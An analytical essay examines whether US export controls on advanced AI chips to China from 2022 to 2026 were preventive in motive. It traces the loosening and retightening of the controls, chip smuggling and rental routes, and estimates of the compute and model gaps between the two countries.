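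The military argument also concerns the future. Most existing weapons do not need the newest chips. Bradford, Li and Waxman note in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the latest American stealth fighter uses 90-nanometre chips, a technology about twenty years old. Advanced chips matter more for simulating nuclear explosions and for military AI, some of which China already had and some of which officials expected it to develop. The emphasis on the future was stronger by December 2024, when BIS justified its new controls by citing China's goal of a world-class military by 2049 and said that a self-sufficient chip industry was critical to that goal.

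BIS named no change in Chinese behaviour that would end the 2022 controls, and said only that it would replace them if other countries agreed on joint ones. A response to conduct alone would more naturally include terms for lifting the controls. Past conduct helps explain why officials distrusted China, but the breadth of the controls makes more sense as a response to what they thought China could become.

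### Lead and timing

Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead and the older policy were both openly about relative position, but the older policy aimed to keep a gap and the new one aimed to widen it. CSIS expected BIS to hold the chip thresholds constant while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that officials instead planned annual updates to keep up with advances in chips, and the 2023 update covered more chips.

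The policy therefore goes beyond prevention and only partly fits the concept. In the bargaining model, a declining state wants to stop its odds from getting worse. A state that widens its lead also shifts power in its own favour, which gives its rival reason to fear the future. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* describes the same change as a move from a defensive posture of containing China's rise to an offensive one of imposing steep costs.

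The timing of the controls better supports calling them preventive. Levy's phrase for the preventive motive, "better now than later", also fits Rasser and Wolf's argument about why the administration acted in 2022. Critics thought it should have saved its leverage, since China might depend even more on American chips if Washington waited. The computing power needed for the final training run of a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, which would mean a 64-fold increase in five years.

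Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could predict Chinese progress well enough to choose a better moment. Researchers had strong reasons to find methods that used less compute, and Chinese developers could rent computing power abroad, which the controls still allowed. Nvidia was also releasing the H100, a much better chip than the A100.

Rasser and Wolf, however, worried about losing a commercial chokepoint, which can weaken even if the military balance stays the same. The logic resembles that of preventive war, but a government that acts too late loses a means of pressure without necessarily facing a stronger enemy.

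The officials interviewed for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also believed that the United States would lose by waiting. They expected AI capability to rise exponentially with computing power, so that small measures at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large effects later. The Pentagon also feared that China's armed forces were catching up. Treasury officials disagreed with the others about the remedy. They expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They thought that a ban would push it to build its own supply, whereas continued sales would keep it dependent and give the United States leverage in negotiations over AI. Both sides were arguing about how strong and how independent China would become.

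These interviews are good evidence of motive, but the former officials were describing their own decisions years later, after AI had become far more prominent. Some remembered the controls as essential to winning a race to AGI, a reason BIS did not give in 2022.

Diplomacy also influenced the date. Officials had an initial plan by late 2021 but argued over it for most of another year. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China reacted angrily. One official said the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Officials would probably not have waited so long if they had thought every month was decisive.

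### One rival

The 2022 controls were aimed at China. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* describes post-Cold War export controls as "overtly not focused on specific countries". Those controls covered goods with an identifiable use in weapons, whoever the buyer was. ChinaTalk attributes the change to China's efforts to acquire commercial technology for its armed forces.

The exceptions BIS made show that it wanted to limit Chinese companies' capability. It promised to judge applications for chipmaking tools case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, but applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories. The policy still mainly targeted China after BIS extended the controls to other countries in 2023, since Rhodium Group interprets the extension as a way to stop China from getting round the rules. Officials also compared their plans to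 a non-proliferation regime for supercomputers, but they wanted to keep large clusters in trusted countries in order to keep them from China.

The controls targeted only China and aimed for the largest possible lead over it, so they look more like a response to a rival's rise than a general safeguard against dangerous technology. Targeting one country does not by itself prove a preventive motive, because governments also punish individual countries for what they have done.

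### Containment, economic war and the official reply

The critics who used the strongest language did not always mean that the controls were preventive. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, wrote about the rule in Foreign Policy in October 2022. *US waging 'unilateral' economic and tech war to halt China's rise*, a Geopolitical Economy Report article hostile to American policy, quotes him as calling it a "form of economic containment". Bateman thought that most of the damage would be economic and out of proportion to the military concerns that Washington cited. He also thought the rule focused on thwarting Chinese capabilities "at a broad and fundamental level", which is the closest he came to calling it preventive. He still supported restrictions, but wanted them to be narrower and introduced step by step.

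Bradford and colleagues used the phrase "economic bomb", but they argued that governments wage much of this rivalry through law and that pressure from voters and companies holds them back from escalation. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* applies game theory to the controls, treating them as a contest in which the United States uses its existing advantages to force hard choices on China, which sounds more like coercion. A state may use export controls to change a rival's behaviour, to punish it or to weaken it, but they are preventive only when the aim is to weaken the rival to forestall its rise. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, wrote that the controls were intended to "fatally undermine" Chinese chip fabrication, which fits the preventive reading better.

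American officials replied that the controls were narrow and served national security. Sullivan described them as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict protection for a few critical technologies while other trade continued. There is evidence for this. CSIS noted that the chip thresholds affected a small part of the market and said the policy was not decoupling "yet". In 2022 BIS also let foreign companies keep assembling and testing restricted chips in China for six months if the chips were for customers elsewhere.

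But the "small yard" of restricted technologies grew in 2023 and 2024, and officials disagreed about its boundaries. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the phrase had meant "too many things to too many people". Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) argued that Sullivan's new goal had in practice ended the distinction between civilian and military uses of advanced chips and supercomputers.

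Even if the controls had stayed limited to a few technologies, that would be better evidence against the claim that the United States was decoupling from China than against the claim that the controls were preventive. A state can try to stop a rival's rise without cutting off all trade, by restricting only the few goods it expects to matter most for future power. Sullivan said he chose his three groups of technologies on this basis.

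Beijing did not accept the official account. At a meeting with President Biden in Bali in November 2022, Xi Jinping condemned technology wars and the cutting of supply chains. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted that the rule would confirm Beijing's belief that Washington wanted to block its rise. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* argues that excluding China from such important industries threatens its leaders' core concerns, including their legitimacy and economic growth. Beijing's reaction matters for the risk of war regardless of Washington's intent, but it is weak evidence of that intent.

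### Refusing to sell

Even if all of this is true, one could object that a refusal to sell is lawful and reversible, and kills no one. The last point is decisive against treating the controls as a kind of war. Much of the moral case against preventive war is that it kills people over something their government has not done and may never do. Export controls can make people poorer, and a long embargo on essential goods can do worse, but a shortage of advanced AI chips is not comparable to bombing.

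The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority under American law to restrict goods that would help other countries' armed forces or undermine American foreign policy, but the legality of the controls under international trade law is disputed. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, records that China brought a case at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, alleging breaches of four agreements and accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

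"Refusing to sell" also understates the policy, because BIS restricts what foreign companies may sell too. In 2023 it claimed jurisdiction over certain lithography machines that contained no American parts, unless the exporting country had equivalent controls. This is coercion of third parties, though it is far from armed attack.

The government can reverse a control by granting a licence, whereas deaths from a military strike are permanent. It can also offer to lift the control in return for concessions, which it cannot do with a completed strike. But if the officials were right that an early lead in AI compounds, a few years without chips could leave a lasting gap, and China would have reason to keep building its own supply even after sales resumed.

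The October 2022 controls resemble preventive war in much of their motive but not in their means. US officials feared what China would be able to do, wanted to act before their leverage weakened, and directed the controls at one rival. It is also uncertain whether the controls took the place of force, since former officials described a choice between tighter and looser controls and did not mention attacking China's chip industry as an alternative.

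## How the controls were loosened, traded and tightened in 2025 and 2026

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to bring most of the world's trade in AI chips under licence. On 15 January 2025, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. It let 18 close allies and partners buy almost freely, kept the ban on China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and limited how much computing power everyone else could import. It also required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run) of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had to comply with most of the changes by 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

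Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS promised a new system. No general replacement appeared for eighteen months. In the meantime, the government made its chip policy towards China mostly through decisions about individual chips.

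### The H20 and the 15 percent

The first of these chips was the H20, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to fit under the limits of October 2023. It computes slowly for an AI chip, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

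The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the chip controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London.

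In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that the H20 was obsolete. The arrangement raised legal problems because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment.

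China then discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to answer claims that the H20 contained security flaws, and officials pressed companies to explain why they needed American chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

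### Rare earths and the truce

China had a chokepoint of its own because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and some Western car factories soon ran short of magnets.

On 30 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which brought thousands of subsidiaries under the restrictions. On 9 October China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The BIS suspension runs from 10 November 2025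 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

The truce appears to have restrained BIS in other ways. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), that the Commerce Department had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek. Its two sources said the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing.

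### The H200

Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's (about 2,400) and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but attached conditions. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short. For each product, they could send China at most half the computing power they had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips came from Taiwan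 and had to pass through the United States on their way to China, the US government could collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

Few H200s reached China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let the chip in, although Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that exports had been "minimal". Quaggin (2026) notes in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that these were the first deliveries since Trump cleared the sales. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and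 had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

Kessler's testimony makes the American decision harder to judge. The United States had agreed to sell powerful chips, but China received very few of them, partly because Beijing did not want its companies to depend on them. Deliveries alone would suggest that the ban had never ended. Licences are better evidence of what American leaders were willing to allow, and the United States licensed sales to some of the largest AI developers in China.

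On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to AI models, forcing Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order of that month disclaimed any licence requirement. In the same months, the department was approving Chinese purchases of the H200, so officials appeared more worried about access to finished American models than about chips that could help China train its own.

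### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company time on chips that Nvidia could not ship to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

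The end of the diffusion rule had also made it unclear whether BIS still enforced a requirement, in place since 2023, that exporters get a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026. The guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also let data-centre operators acting in good faith keep using chips they already had. Members of Congress from both parties attacked BIS at the July hearing. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why Chinese companies should keep chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200, that might have been smuggled.

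The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Reports give different dates for this rule. BIS dated its press release 15 November and filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, but under that text the rule took effect only when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

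The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Clusters that train leading models can hold more than 100,000 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add together the computing power of data centres they have linked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model that way.

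An operator that buys chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to Chinese companies. Operators that served such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule gives this period only to these data centres, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as one for companies with pending chip sales. BIS exempted recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies. It promised to review other applications case by case, so the rule is less strict than a ban.

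BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and Entity List additions among the penalties the Commerce Department could impose on countries that tolerate evasion.

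The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. This was unusual because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts such rules itself and asks other departments for comments. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". Bessent had publicly accused the department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

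### Congress and the Shenzhen summit

Members of Congress meanwhile tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 they moved to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed.

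The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls and require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by 4 December. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, so the sponsors' agreement does not guarantee a law.

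The president was negotiating with China at the same time. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and were due to meet again in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the earlier meetings extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts. The Shenzhen meeting left the chip disputes unresolved. Three days after BIS filed the remote-access rule, the two leaders praised their friendship in public while China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China had also suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) noted that this suspension was due to expire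 later that month.

### Why sell a rival the means to catch up

A state that feared a decisive power shift would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips that could cause it in return for a share of the revenue. Huang estimated in May 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips could soon be worth about $50 billion. If Nvidia had won all of it, the government's 25 percent share would have been $12.5 billion, less than 0.2 percent of annual federal spending. Money alone can't explain the sales if American leaders believed that the chips could decide which country was stronger.

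Perhaps they did not believe it. Trump dismissed the H20 as obsolete and kept the Blackwell generation out of the deals. This resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022, under which a lead of a generation or two was enough. The cap on H200 sales fits the same idea, since it would leave American customers with at least twice as much H200 computing power as Chinese customers. But the November rule is hard to reconcile with doubt about AI itself. BIS justified it by warning that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, and it replaced the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as an executive order required. American leaders may have thought that AI mattered greatly but doubted that older chips would let China catch up, which is a narrower and more plausible doubt.

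US officials may also have allowed chip sales to keep China dependent. Lutnick said so openly in July 2025, and Huang similarly argued to Trump that American companies competing abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. On this reasoning, a sale can be preventive because it takes customers away from Huawei and leaves the United States able to cut off supplies later. But the threat of a cutoff affects only future purchases. By banning the H20 in April 2025 and allowing it again in July, the government also showed buyers how quickly it could cut them off. Beijing's pressure on its companies to buy Chinese chips was a sensible response, and it made the dependence strategy much less likely to work.

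Another problem with this explanation is that it counts both bans and sales as prevention, so no decision about chips could be evidence against the preventive reading. A strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips should at least combine generous chip sales with strict limits on the machines China needs to make its own. The government broadly kept its limits on chipmaking equipment while it licensed the H20 and H200. This gives some support to the preventive reading, but it equally supports the view that officials were selling whatever they thought they could spare.

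The best-supported explanation is that the administration traded controls for other things it wanted. Lutnick and Bessent both described the H20 decision as part of a bargain, and the government suspended its ownership rule when China suspended its rare-earth measures. Meeks, a political opponent, also said that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". This does not necessarily mean that leaders thought the power shift was small. A shortage of magnets could stop factories and delay weapons within months, while the effect of a few hundred thousand chips on the military balance was distant and uncertain.

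In the version of the bargaining model where war is very costly, denial is worth 0.2 to the declining state, so that state should give up denial in return for anything worth more than 0.2. A government can therefore fear a rival's rise and still rationally sell it chips, if it has ruled out war and the rival offers, or threatens to withhold, something valuable enough.

The trade explanation fits November 2026 less well. BIS published the remote-access rule on the day of a summit, while China was threatening to retaliate, and nobody has identified a concession that Washington was seeking with it. Disagreement inside the government explains the rule better. Treasury, where some officials had argued for continued sales under Biden, now wanted tighter controls, as did the National Security Council. The Commerce Department resisted, and Congress was preparing to act whatever the president agreed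 with Xi. According to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, officials in Beijing also attributed the new curbs to these divisions. Some American officials probably have a preventive motive, and their influence on policy rises and falls.

The reversals are therefore good evidence against the claim that the United States has acted throughout on a fear strong enough to justify war. When China retaliated in ways that hurt the United States, the administration relaxed some of the controls, and no senior official publicly presented force as the alternative. The reversals are weaker evidence about future policy. Much of China's leverage came from its hold on rare earths, which the United States and its allies are trying to loosen by paying for new mines and refineries. If they succeed, a later administration could restrict chips with less to lose.

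## What the controls have done to China's AI

Tightening the controls again would make sense only if they hold China back, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but the best openly released Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American model.

### The compute gap

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026) summarises an October analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and its share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 10 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to the export controls.

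Epoch's analysts used customs records from Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. These records give a good count of the chips leaving Taiwan but are less reliable on where they end up, since a buyer in Malaysia can resell them. They also omit chips that Chinese companies make and package at home, so China's true share could be somewhat higher.

In September, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put China's share of global computing capacity at 21 percent, much higher than Epoch's figure, and the American share at 46 percent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu counted computing capacity of every kind, while Epoch counted only AI chips, which matter more here. Even on Wu's count, the United States has more than twice as much capacity as China.

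### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that one Ascend 910C performs about a third as well as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends, more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system, and has almost double the computing power. It costs more to power, but it shows that Huawei can build clusters as powerful as Nvidia's from weaker chips if it can make enough of them.

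Huawei's output therefore matters more than the speed of each chip. SemiAnalysis separately forecast that Huawei would make millions of chips in one year but run short of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricts, in the next. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single site is weak evidence about national output, but a country with plenty of good chips would probably have built a larger one.

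### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, with a median of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed on simple 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. This makes different chips comparable but leaves out other things that affect performance, such as memory.

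Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations alleging that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

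Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The two methods also share some cases and press reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

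If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. That would mean China held about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, close to the October figure, and would have held about 6 percent without smuggling.

SemiAnalysis has since published a larger claim, in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The number of chips this represents depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts it at up to 1.5 million.

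The public evidence for the claim is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China's customs service classifies goods by where they were made and Taiwan's by where they are going. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan when it reaches China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers China imports from Taiwan contain AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar mismatch in earlier data, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion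 of exports.

Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That $11 billion would buy about 325,000 chips at the price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 each. The trade statistics are good evidence that smuggling is large, but they account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and its belief that the largest flow is re-exports from the United States. The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is still compatible with Epoch's, since Epoch's ends with 2025 and SemiAnalysis's covers a later period as well.

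Rented chips come on top of these totals. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". He thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Trump allowed their sale. Megaspeed alone bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips.

Megaspeed's case also shows how uncertain the smuggling figures are. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch's list of allegations includes about 111,000 H100-equivalents from Megaspeed, more than a third of the total, so its estimate would fall if Nvidia is right. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips had reached China.

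Other evidence points to smuggling by many routes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced restricted chips to Chinese universities and through traders in Southeast Asia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) covers research that found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents show that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, the success of China's leading open model is partly evidence of evasion and weaker evidence that China can manage with its own chips.

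The rental trade is already shrinking after the November rule. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad, which would increase their reliance on smuggled and Chinese-made chips.

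### A model gap of months

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so this comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how far behind an open-weight model is by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so any single reading depends on who released a model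 last.

An average over many releases is steadier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months, but the change is too small to prove that the gap is widening. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. On Mozilla's figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would be catching up.

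The gap looks larger on tests that are harder to game. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. On those tests, the gap appears to have been smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Cybersecurity matters more to armed forces than most of the skills that benchmarks test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks.

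These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a Chinese company could also be holding back a better closed model. The evidence supports a lag of three to five months on broad public measures and perhaps twice that on more demanding ones.

### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

A leading model needs less compute for its final training run than the national totals suggest. Anthropic's chief science officer reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days.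 That many chips is about 5 percent of Epoch's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Better algorithms spread easily because researchers publish their methods and change jobs, and developers can download and study rivals' open models. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, without paying for the expensive experiments behind the stronger model. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of China's progress comes from copying, since a distilled model need not look different from one trained on other data.

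These explanations apply better to a country following closely behind than to one that wants to lead, because a leader has nobody to copy. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If China had as much research labour as the United States but a seventh of the research compute, its own research would move at about 42 percent of the American speed, and China would fall further behind every year. A lag that stays at three or four months suggests China gains a good deal from work done elsewhere.

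The exponents are a modelling assumption, and a country's total compute is a poor measure of how much its researchers use. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and other uses, such as recommending videos and products. A Chinese developer that concentrated its chips on research could come much closer to an American one than the national shares imply.

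Compute could matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because a country short of chips would also be short of AI systems to do it. Tadepalli argues that extra compute already explains more than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration in research, after allowing for the compute the company would have added to keep pace with its AI tools.

A chip shortage may also hurt a company's business before it hurts its models' scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in areas where they can train directly on feedback from their users, and treats the long-term contest as mainly about revenue. Serving each extra user takes computing power, so a company with few chips will earn less and learn less from its customers even if its model scores well on benchmarks.

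### The China without controls

None of this measures the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how China's AI would have developed without them. Chinese developers might have matched or overtaken American ones if they had had unlimited Nvidia chips, so the small gap between the two countries' models does not prove that the controls failed. The large compute gap might also have existed without the controls, because American companies might have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

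China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because its chips are weaker. The gap of about 8 percentage points is one rough estimate of how much the controls have reduced China's share. The estimate is too high if Chinese companies would have bought Huawei's chips even without the controls, and too low if they would have bought many more Nvidia chips than the total number of chips they now have. Since 2025, Beijing's own choices have also caused some of the shortage, though it might have chosen differently if Washington had never cut off supplies.

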